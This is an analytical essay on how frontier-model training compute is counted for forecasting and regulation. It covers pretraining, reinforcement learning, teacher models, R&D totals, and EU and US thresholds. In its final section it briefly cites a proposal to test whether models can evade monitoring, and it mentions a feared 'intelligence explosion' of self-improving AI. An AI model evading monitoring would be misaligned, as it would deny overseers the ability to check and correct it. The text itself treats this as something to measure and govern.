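OpenAI could instead have given GPT-4.5 the same post-training, or given a smaller model enough post-training to match GPT-4.5's total training compute. Epoch AI thinks either would have taken too long. Large models need more time and compute to attempt each task, the methods needed a lot of testing, and good training tasks were scarce. Anthropic's models were also ahead at coding, and many people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Epoch AI suspects that GPT-4.5 was an attempt to build GPT-5.

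Whether compute rose or fell from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 depends on what the total includes:

| What the total covers | Change from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | Probably down |
| Post-training | Probably up |
| Final training run | Very likely down |
| OpenAI's R&D compute spending, 2024 to 2025 | Up, from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion |

Both spending figures are estimates based on press reports. If OpenAI spread the cost of its research chips over four years rather than the two Epoch AI assumed, the 2024 figure would be $7 billion, still below the projection for 2025. Epoch AI concludes that GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 did, once experiments are included.

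The $5 billion and $9 billion, however, cover everything OpenAI was researching in each calendar year, including later models, so they aren't the development costs of the two models. Comparing the 12 months before each release would be fairer. If spending was even within each year, OpenAI spent about $5.7 billion on R&D compute in the year before GPT-4.5 and $7.3 billion in the year before GPT-5, an increase of about 30% rather than 80%. The two periods also overlap by seven months, so about $3.6 billion of the same spending appears in both. These estimates still show an increase, but the evidence for it is weaker than the annual figures suggest.

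Counting the compute used to train a teacher model could also reverse the comparison. Epoch AI raises the possibility that a developer uses a larger model to generate data for a smaller one. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it used GPT-4.5 this way for GPT-5, but if it did, and GPT-5's total included GPT-4.5's training compute, GPT-5's total would have to be higher than GPT-4.5's.

A database that records final training runs will show a fall from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. The fall is correct under that rule, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI was short of compute or cutting back. Epoch AI considered it temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training would soon be so large that expanding it further would require expanding the whole run. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, but Ritchie found no developer-published compute figures for any leading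 model, so outsiders can't yet check the prediction.

### Anthropic's ceiling of 10^26 FLOP

Kaplan disclosed that most of the 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, one of the few recent statements about training compute from a leading developer. The disclosure covers some of the models that advanced the frontier, and backslashN quotes Anthropic as saying that many used "considerably less". According to Faisal, Kaplan also wrote that outsiders have long overestimated the compute used by the biggest models.

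According to backslashN, McCandlish's clarification covered all of post-training, including reinforcement learning. But the reports of it don't specify whether the figure includes the compute for generating attempts as well as learning from them, or the compute for graders, teachers and synthetic data.

They also leave open how Anthropic counted models built on earlier ones. In a comment on backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov, who makes his own estimates of training compute, guesses from the loss figures that Anthropic keeps pretraining the same weights across several releases. Suppose a base model took 8 × 10^25 FLOP and Anthropic built four successive releases on it, each adding 1.5 × 10^25. The lineage totals would be 9.5 × 10^25, 1.1 × 10^26, 1.25 × 10^26 and 1.4 × 10^26, so only the first release would be below the ceiling, and the statement about "most" models would be false. If the three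 later releases counted only their new training, all four would be below the ceiling and the statement would be true.

The word "most" also allows for exceptions. Nesov points out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26 without contradicting the statement. Since a frontier trend line tracks the largest runs, the exceptions could be the models that belong on it.

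Nesov's own estimates show how an outsider can overestimate training compute. He had guessed that the initial training of Claude Opus 4 took 3 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit format, using about 50,000 H100s. After the disclosure, he guessed that Anthropic had used 16-bit arithmetic, with 25,000 H100s and about a quarter as many operations. The operation count fell more than the chip count because an H100 does 16-bit arithmetic at half the speed. Epoch AI's database doesn't adjust for number format, so a developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can double its recorded compute with the same chips and training time.

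If estimates are too high for recent models but right for earlier ones, the estimated growth rate is also too high. Suppose a two-year trend shows compute growing by a factor of 4 each year, but the final estimates are three times too high. The true factor is then 2.3. Correcting the same error in an eight-year trend would only lower the factor from 4 to 3.5. If outsiders overestimated compute by the same factor throughout, the totals would be wrong but the growth rate would be right. Kaplan's statement doesn't show which of these happened, because it gives a ceiling for one year's models and no figures for earlier ones.

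Anthropic's spending has a much clearer trend. It rose about 90-fold, from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to You. This spending also pays for experiments and serving customers, so it can keep growing at this pace even if most final training runs stay below 10^26 FLOP.

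## How far can one model's total move?

Outsiders have to guess both how much compute went into a Claude model and which parts of it Anthropic counted. This section uses a hypothetical model so that the amount of compute stays fixed and only the counting rule changes. The figures below are illustrative and leave out small items such as attention, graders and failed steps.

The developer's work had four parts:

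- It pretrained a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens.
- It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model generated 4 trillion tokens of rollouts and trained on all of them once.
- A teacher with 500 billion active parameters had written 4 trillion of the 15 trillion pretraining tokens for this model, and the developer kept that text private.
- The developer had trained the teacher on 15 trillion tokens in an earlier budget period.

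A leading company could plausibly use this arrangement. In a comment on backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Opus 4 has about 450 billion active parameters, close to the size of the hypothetical teacher. He also speculates that Opus 4.8 was trained partly by distillation from Mythos, a stronger Anthropic model.

### Five totals for the same model

The formulas from earlier sections give the compute for each part:

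pretraining = 6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

reinforcement learning = 8 × 10^11 × (4 × 10^12) = 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP

data generation = 2 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^24 FLOP

teacher training = 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP

Experiments need one more assumption. Suppose the final training run, which is pretraining plus reinforcement learning, made up 20% of the developer's R&D operations in the current budget period. For comparison, the shares of spending that Denain and Wu report run from 9.6 to 22.6%. At 20%:

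R&D compute = (1.22 × 10^25) ÷ 0.2 = 6.1 × 10^25 FLOP

That figure already includes the final run and the data generation, but not the teacher's training, which belongs to the earlier period. Adding the teacher's training brings the total to 6.1 × 10^25 plus 4.5 × 10^25, or 1.06 × 10^26 FLOP.

| What the total covers | Running total in FLOP | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? | Who would count this way |
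|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 9 × 10^24 | No | No | An outsider who applies 6ND to the published size and dataset |
| Final training run | 1.22 × 10^25 | Yes | No | California and New York, on the most natural reading; Erben and colleagues; probably Epoch AI |
| Plus data generation | 1.62 × 10^25 | Yes | No | The EU, for its 10^25 threshold |
| Plus the teacher's training | 6.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No | Someone who counts every model that this one depended on, but no experiments |
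| Plus the rest of R&D | 1.06 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Casper and colleagues by default, if all the research served this model |

The highest total is about twelve times the lowest. The R&D figure and the total that includes the teacher are both 6.1 × 10^25, but only by coincidence. Adding them to get 1.22 × 10^26 would count the final run and the data generation twice.

The Frontier Model Forum is hard to place in the table because its principles don't mention synthetic data, so they could lead to either 1.22 or 1.62 × 10^25. The Forum does exclude the teacher's training from the student's total, because it treats separately trained systems as separate models unless the developer has also trained them together.

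Under the European rules, the developer has to notify the European Commission and give its estimate to two significant figures, here 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Counting data generation also changes when the model crosses the threshold. Generating the teacher's text takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP before pretraining begins, so the running total reaches 10^25 after 10 trillion of the 15 trillion pretraining tokens. If data generation isn't counted, the total reaches 10^25 only during reinforcement learning, after 1.25 trillion rollout tokens. The developer has to estimate the total in advance, so it shouldn't wait for either point.

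In the United States, whether data generation counts makes no difference to the invented model, since 1.22 × 10^25 and 1.62 × 10^25 are both far below the threshold of 10^26. To cross it, a state would have to count both the teacher's training and most of the developer's research. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), California's law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and which companies to cover is one of the choices that will shape how California manages risks.

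Even the widest total puts the model only just above 10^26 operations. That total would fall slightly below 10^26 if a seventh of the research outside the final run and data generation had served other models. It would also fall below 10^26 if the final run made up 23% of R&D operations instead of 20%. The other four totals are all below 10^26, so a developer using any of them could truthfully say that the model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, as Kaplan said of most of the 2026 Claude models.

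### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row of the next table changes one fact about the model and leaves the others unchanged. The units are 10^24 FLOP, so the thresholds appear as 10 and 100. The compute for the remaining R&D stays fixed, so the final run is no longer exactly 20% of the total in every row.

| Case | Pretraining | Final run | Plus data generation | Plus teacher's training | Plus rest of R&D |
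|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9 | 12.2 | 16.2 | 61 | 106 |
| 10 trillion tokens inherited, only new work counted | 3 | 6.2 | 10.2 | 55 | 100 |
| Teacher's text published, EU exemption applied | 9 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 61 | 106 |
| One rollout in ten kept | 9 | 19.4 | 23.4 | 68 | 113 |
| Teacher's training divided among four students | 9 | 12.2 | 16.2 | 27 | 72 |

#### Inherited pretraining

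In the first variation, the developer started from an earlier release instead of random weights. That release had trained on 10 trillion tokens, and the developer trained it on another 5 trillion, including the teacher's text. The earlier training took 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Someone who counts only new work therefore gets 6.2 × 10^24 for the final run, about half the original figure, although the finished weights have been through the same training.

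The European and Californian rules both include the original training, so their totals stay at 1.62 and 1.22 × 10^25 instead of dropping to that lower figure.

The widest total falls to exactly 10^26 operations if it covers only new work. The American laws apply to models trained with *more* than that, so the model would no longer cross the threshold even if every other item counted.

#### Published data

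If the developer publishes the teacher's text before training, the European exemption for public data appears to remove 4 × 10^24 FLOP from the total. The chips perform the same operations either way, and the wider totals in the table don't change because they have no such exemption.

Publishing the data wouldn't take this model below the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because its final run alone exceeds that, but it could for a model with less reinforcement learning. With 1 trillion rollout tokens instead of 4 trillion, the final run would take 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP. That would be the whole European total if the data were published, but with private data the total would be 1.38 × 10^25 FLOP.

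#### Discarded rollouts

"One rollout in ten kept" can describe two quite different runs. In the table, the developer still trains on 4 trillion tokens but has to generate 40 trillion to get them:

26 × 10^11 × (4 × 10^12) = 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP

Reinforcement learning then takes more compute than pretraining did. Alternatively, the developer might generate only the original 4 trillion tokens and train on 400 billion of them:

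2 × 10^11 × (4 × 10^12) + 6 × 10^11 × (4 × 10^11) = 1.04 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a tenth as much, and the final run comes to 1.004 × 10^25 FLOP, barely over the European threshold before counting data generation. A developer that discloses only the share of rollouts it kept omits the more important number, the total tokens the model generated.

The Forum's exclusion of discarded branches probably doesn't apply to discarded rollouts, because a rollout is a piece of text and not a version of the model. But a developer could extend the Forum's reasoning to them, since the final model doesn't explicitly include information from rejected rollouts either. If that argument were accepted, only the kept tokens would count, and the final run in the table would fall from 1.94 × 10^25 back to 1.22 × 10^25.

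#### A shared teacher

In the last variation, the developer uses the teacher for four students and divides the teacher's training compute equally among them, so each student's share is 1.125 × 10^25 FLOP. The invented model's total including the teacher falls from 6.1 × 10^25 to 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The widest total falls to 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the American threshold.

The table assumes that the teacher writes new text for each student. If all four students trained on the same text and the developer divided the compute for generating it among them too, the total with the teacher would be about 2.4 × 10^25. The Commission already leaves out the teacher's training, so division changes the European total only if it applies to data generation.

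The developer might not have to report on every student. The Forum proposes that when several variants of one foundation model exceed a threshold, the developer should report only on the best variant in a fixed period, such as six months. Under that proposal, the developer would file one report for four post-trained versions of one pretrained student, but four reports for four separately pretrained students.

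A bigger teacher would raise the total. Nesov considers a case in which Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If such a model had taught the invented student, the total including the teacher's training would exceed 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, more than 34 times the student's pretraining. The twelvefold range is therefore not an upper limit. The table's figures span a 38-fold range, from 3 × 10^24 to 1.13 × 10^26 FLOP, though the lowest and highest describe models with different histories.

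### Comparison with estimation error

An error of 30% in either direction sounds very different from a twelvefold range, partly because the two use different scales. Dividing the highest value by the lowest puts them on the same one:

| Source of the difference | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|
| Utilisation guessed between 30 and 50% | 1.7 |
| EU margin of 30% either way | 1.9 |
| Epoch AI's "Confident" range, a factor of 3 either way | 9 |
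| Five totals for the original model | 12 |
| Epoch AI's "Likely" range, a factor of 10 either way | 100 |
| Epoch AI's "Speculative" range, a factor of 31 either way | About 960 |

For a developer with good records, the choice of rule changes the total much more than measurement error does. Every step in the first table exceeds the European margin, even the smallest, which adds data generation and raises the total by 33%. A developer that reported its California figure to the EU would therefore miss the required accuracy, even if it had measured its training perfectly.

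Smaller choices about what to count can fall within the margin. Generating the rollouts took 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Leaving that out would lower the European total by only 5% and the final-run total by 6.6%, which is slightly more than the 5% that the Frontier Model Forum accepts for approximations.

The error allowed in an estimate can still decide a close case. When the teacher's text is private, the true total is 1.62 × 10^25, and the lowest estimate that meets the European standard is 1.25 × 10^25, because the true total is 30% higher than that. Even this estimate is above the threshold, so the developer has to notify the Commission no matter where in the margin its estimate falls. When the text is public, the true total is 1.22 × 10^25, and an honest estimate could be as low as 9.4 × 10^24. The developer could then meet the accuracy standard and still conclude that its model was below the threshold.

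Outsiders face larger errors. Suppose an outsider knows the chips and running time of the final run but has to guess the utilisation, and the true total is 1.22 × 10^25. Guessing 30% when the truth is 50% gives an estimate of 7.3 × 10^24, and guessing 50% when the truth is 30% gives 2 × 10^25. Epoch AI would normally still call such an estimate "Confident", since only the utilisation is unknown. The "Confident" range around 1.22 × 10^25 runs from about 4 × 10^24 to 3.7 × 10^25, so it includes the first three totals but not the two that contain the teacher's training. A "Speculative" range around the same figure includes all five.

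Different counting rules can also make an error look smaller than it is. Suppose an outsider estimates the model's pretraining compute at 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the true value. That estimate is only 1.7 times the developer's European figure of 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, because the developer's figure also includes reinforcement learning and data generation.

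## Which total should be used for which purpose?

The totals for the hypothetical model run from 9 × 10^24 to 1.06 × 10^26 FLOP, and the right one depends on what someone wants to know. The table lists a suggested boundary for each of five common purposes.

| Purpose | What to count | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting what a model can do | The final training run and any inherited training, with pretraining and reinforcement learning listed separately | FLOP |
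| Deciding which models a regulator should examine | The same, plus data generation, grading and teachers' forward passes done to train this model | FLOP |
| Estimating what a competitor would pay to reproduce it | The final run, plus whatever the competitor can't get elsewhere | Dollars |
| Measuring a developer's investment | All R&D compute over a period, not divided among models | Dollars or chip-hours |
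| Estimating energy use | Everything the chips did, including waiting | Kilowatt-hours |

### Predicting what a model can do

A single total counts all operations equally, though some are more useful than others. The best-known evidence comes from o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while GPT-4o scored 48%. Epoch AI argues that o1's reasoning training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining, and that the same compute would have achieved almost nothing as extra pretraining. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a 10% increase is less than a month's growth.

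Training doesn't explain all of that gain, because o1 also reasons at length before it answers, which takes compute every time someone uses it. The same is true of DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Epoch AI reports that the model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning, which may have taken less than 1% as many operations as pretraining.

Kaplan's recent figures show the same pattern in Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly the same pretraining loss, but Faisal reports that they score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capabilities index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 (about 0.876 against 0.903) but also a lower score (137 against 149). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.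 He concludes that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training. The timing fits Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which dates a 90% acceleration in the best scores to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared.

Pretraining has since started to improve quickly again. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line to OpenAI's figures and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. The gap in loss between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 equals about 15 months of progress at the old rate and two months at the new one. A counting rule that gave reinforcement learning a fixed extra weight would probably have been wrong in one period or the other.

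A simple equation shows how a plain sum can mislead:

score = a + b log P + c log R

Here P is pretraining compute, R is reinforcement learning compute, and a, b and c are constants. An extra operation of pretraining adds b/P to the score, and an extra operation of reinforcement learning adds c/R. If b and c are equal and R is a tenth of P, the reinforcement learning operation adds ten times as much. Once R equals P, the two add the same amount, and the sum becomes a fairly good guide again. Epoch AI instead expects the sum to become a worse guide as post-training grows, provided that the returns stay high at larger scales. The equation is only an illustration, and nobody has published enough data to fit it to frontier models.

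#### Would a wider count predict better?

Counting more categories of compute doesn't always improve a prediction. If every developer's supporting work took four times as much compute as its final run, every wide total would be five times the final-run figure, and a curve fitted to the wide totals would predict just as well as one fitted to final runs alone. If the proportion varies, counting the extra work helps only when models with more of it are more capable than others with the same final-run compute. Some earlier results suggest that they often aren't. Busbridge and colleagues found that two teachers with the same loss should produce equally good students, however much compute each teacher took to train.

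Narrow counts may also miss compute that contributes to a model's performance. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates how efficiently developers turn training compute into performance. It finds DeepSeek 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, and Microsoft 60.5 times. Uncounted compute may explain part of Microsoft's lead. If its models in the study resembled phi-4, whose synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining, including that data would lower the 60.5 to about 48. Including the training of GPT-4o, which generated the data, would lower it much further. But the quality of the data might explain the lead just as well, regardless of how much compute was used to produce it.

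A backtest could show which compute total better predicts test scores. Researchers would fit a forecasting method to older models and check its predictions against newer ones. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six methods this way in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, using inputs such as compute and release date. A similar test could predict scores from final-run compute, from whole-pipeline compute, and from each category of compute as a separate term. The wider count is worth using if it gives smaller errors on the newer models.

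Compute and scores both rise over time, so in the test a count should also have to predict scores better than release date alone does. Every model should get the same tools and the same time to reason. Using separate terms nearly always improves the fit to the older models, because there are more terms, so only the errors on newer models matter. The test would be hard to run mainly because it requires itemised compute for dozens of models, and developers publish almost none for the leading ones.

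### Deciding which models a regulator should examine

A regulator can accept a rougher measure than a forecaster can if a compute threshold only decides which models get a closer look. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, argue for using compute this way. They say that compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but they call compute a very crude proxy for risk because none of these correlations is perfect. Still, a developer can estimate compute before training starts, and a cloud provider can help to check it without seeing how the model works. Tests of the model itself would then determine which safeguards it needs. European law already uses a similar threshold for online platforms, requiring those with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the risks they pose.

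Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pretraining compute. This made sense in 2024 because scaling laws described pretraining, fine-tuning typically took about 1% as much compute, and remeasuring every fine-tuned version would have burdened many companies. Reinforcement learning has since made the 1% figure obsolete for leading models. Remeasuring would still burden companies that adapt someone else's model, but the original developer can easily add its own post-training compute to the total.

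They would allow for post-training by setting the threshold lower, perhaps by a factor of ten. That works if post-training improves all models by about the same amount. They expected that post-training wouldn't let a model overtake others with far more pretraining, but o3's lead over GPT-4.5 is a reason to doubt this.

Casper and colleagues object to narrow counts because developers can shift work into categories that aren't counted. A narrow count therefore becomes a worse guide to capability once a law depends on it. They quote Jón Danielsson's warning that "any statistical relationship will break down when used for policy purposes."

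Wide counts, however, are much harder to check. A final run is usually one long job on a known cluster, while research consists of thousands of short jobs for many purposes. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that companies don't always track the exact compute they use for training. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the industry has no standard for recording compute, and practices can differ even between divisions of one large company. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the European, American and British regimes it reviews all rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check.

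A wide count of a model's training compute also includes compute for research that served other models. In the earlier example with three releases, the smallest model's total varied elevenfold depending on how the developer divided its experiments. Casper and colleagues accept that basic research will always be a grey area and would rely on detailed reports to keep developers honest about it.

A reasonable compromise is to count the final run, any inherited training, and the supporting work that a developer ran or paid for to train the model. This supporting work includes rollouts, generated data, grading and a teacher model's forward passes, all of which a developer can log. The total leaves out general research and the teacher's own training, so developers would still have some incentive to shift compute there. Company-wide rules can address that shift better than expanding each model's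 total.

The threshold also has to match what is counted. If wide totals are typically five times the final run, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP for wide totals covers about the same models as one of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for final runs. Legislators who widen the count without raising the number therefore lower the threshold in effect. For the hypothetical model, the widest total is twelve times the narrowest, which is equivalent to about 21 months of growth at a factor of four a year.

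Another option is to set separate limits for different kinds of training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which give numerical thresholds. One would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23. The lower limit makes sense if post-training adds more capability. But the agreement would have to define where pretraining ends, and mid-training could plausibly count as either pretraining or post-training.

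### Reproduction, investment and energy

A competitor's cost to reproduce a model depends on what the competitor already has. The next table shows the cost of the hypothetical model on H100 chips at $2 an hour each. It assumes 23% utilisation for training and 10% for reinforcement learning and data generation, in line with the ranges that Denain and Wu use. It also assumes 23% for research, which is probably too high.

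| What the competitor lacks | Work it has to pay for | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Only the finished weights | Pretraining and reinforcement learning | $40 million |
| The synthetic text as well | The above, plus data generation | $62 million |
| The teacher as well | The above, plus training the teacher | $172 million |
| The recipe as well | The above, plus the rest of the R&D | $280 million |

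The last row assumes the competitor would need as many experiments as the original developer, which is too pessimistic if some methods are public. FLOP would be a misleading unit here. Generating the data takes less than half as many operations as pretraining but costs slightly more, because generation uses the chips less efficiently.

Cost estimates depend heavily on utilisation, the share of their peak speed that the chips achieve. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million for the final run alone, at $1.80 per H100-hour. To meet that estimate with 16-bit arithmetic, the chips would need about 72% utilisation. At 40%, the same run would cost about $126 million.

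R&D compute for the whole company over a stated period is the best measure of a developer's investment. It includes failed runs, unreleased models and idle chips because the company paid for them. A teacher model counts once, in the period when the company trained it. For comparing research effort between years, chip-hours adjusted for chip speed are better than dollars because the price of compute falls. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of compute a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years.

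Energy use depends on how long the chips run and how much power they draw. For the hypothetical model, reinforcement learning takes about a third as many operations as pretraining but, under the same assumptions, four fifths as many chip-hours. It probably uses between a third and four fifths as much energy as pretraining, because chips draw less power while they wait for data. Recomputed activations and repeated steps also belong in an energy estimate.

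CSET notes that developers who report on a final run usually leave out the runs before it. An estimate of a model's lifetime compute should also include the compute used to serve users, which can exceed all the rest. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* cites a report that use took about four times as much compute as training. At that ratio, training accounts for only about a fifth of the total.

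### Itemised reports and cost thresholds

Casper and colleagues propose that developers file itemised reports that an auditor can check, much like financial accounts, with reasons for each estimate and exemption. For the hypothetical model, the report would give separate figures for pretraining, reinforcement learning, data generation, the teacher and the research. A forecaster could then count pretraining and reinforcement learning, and a regulator could also count data generation, without either having to accept the other's definition of training compute.

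Itemising still requires a standard that defines the stages and specifies how to record a dataset that five models share. A law with a single threshold would also have to state which entries to add up. Developers may object to publishing the breakdown, because the balance between pretraining and reinforcement learning shows competitors where to put their own compute. They could file it confidentially, but then outside researchers couldn't use it to test the counting rules.

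Casper and colleagues also want a separate threshold for cost, so that a model could qualify by either route. Machine-written data takes a lot of compute but costs little. If a developer paid people to write the data instead, which takes no compute but costs a lot, its compute total would fall and its cost total would rise. Cost is also easier to establish when a developer buys services from another company and can't see how much compute they took.

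A cost threshold would have to specify whose prices to use, over how many years to spread the cost of chips, and how to treat payments to people who write data. Casper and colleagues exclude human labour from their definition of development, yet their case for a cost threshold depends partly on counting data that people wrote. Falling compute prices would also weaken the threshold over time. If the compute that a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, $100 million buys about 2.7 times as much after three years.

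### Disclosure by company

In November 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed that companies regularly disclose how they divide all their compute and have an independent auditor verify the figures. Each company would log its jobs in chip-hours, convert the different chips to a common unit, and sort the work by purpose. In an illustrative disclosure, 64% of compute goes to R&D on capabilities and 19% to serving customers, with the rest split among safety classifiers, other research and idle chips.

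The disclosures would support a second proposal, to move compute away from capabilities research. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of compute from January 2027 would cause a one-year delay in an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself.

This approach doesn't require anyone to assign an experiment to a model, and moving work from training to data generation doesn't affect the result, since both count as capabilities research. But that category is hard to define. Dean and Larsen include anything that improves capabilities at all, even if it also improves safety, and they admit that they can't give a crisp definition. If a company doubles its chips and keeps the same percentages, its capabilities research doubles too, so regulators would also need absolute amounts. They would still need some measure for individual models, because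 a company's allocation doesn't show which of its models to test.

### Pretraining loss

Measuring models by loss would avoid counting operations, so nobody would have to decide whether a teacher model or a failed run belonged in the total. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that developers share the loss of their pretrained models, or perplexity, which expresses the same quantity on another scale. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests using it to set common limits that developers wouldn't cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss reflects better methods and data as well as more compute, so two models with the same loss would count equally even if one had taken ten times as many operations to train.

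Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool and supports sharing it, but opposes relying on it for a limit. His main objection, according to Faisal, is that loss indicates the least a model can do, not the most. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. It could also push developers towards smaller pretrained models with heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that Anthropic also worries developers could use the delay to find better training methods. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, share this worry because progress could then jump if the limit ended. They still think a limit on loss would be better than none.

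Developers would have to agree on what text to test their models on. OpenAI used text from its own codebase, which other companies can't see, and Anthropic measured loss on different data, so their figures aren't comparable. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could create a shared test fairly easily. The rules would also have to cover models that divide text into tokens differently and models that aren't pretrained to predict the next token. Someone would need to check that a developer hadn't made its model's loss look worse without making the model less capable, but Pachocki doesn't specify who.

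Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measures: a capability score after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would verify them. The capability score would reflect reinforcement learning, which loss does not, but it depends on which tests it includes and how long the model may reason. It also can't be measured until the model exists, whereas a developer can estimate compute before training begins.
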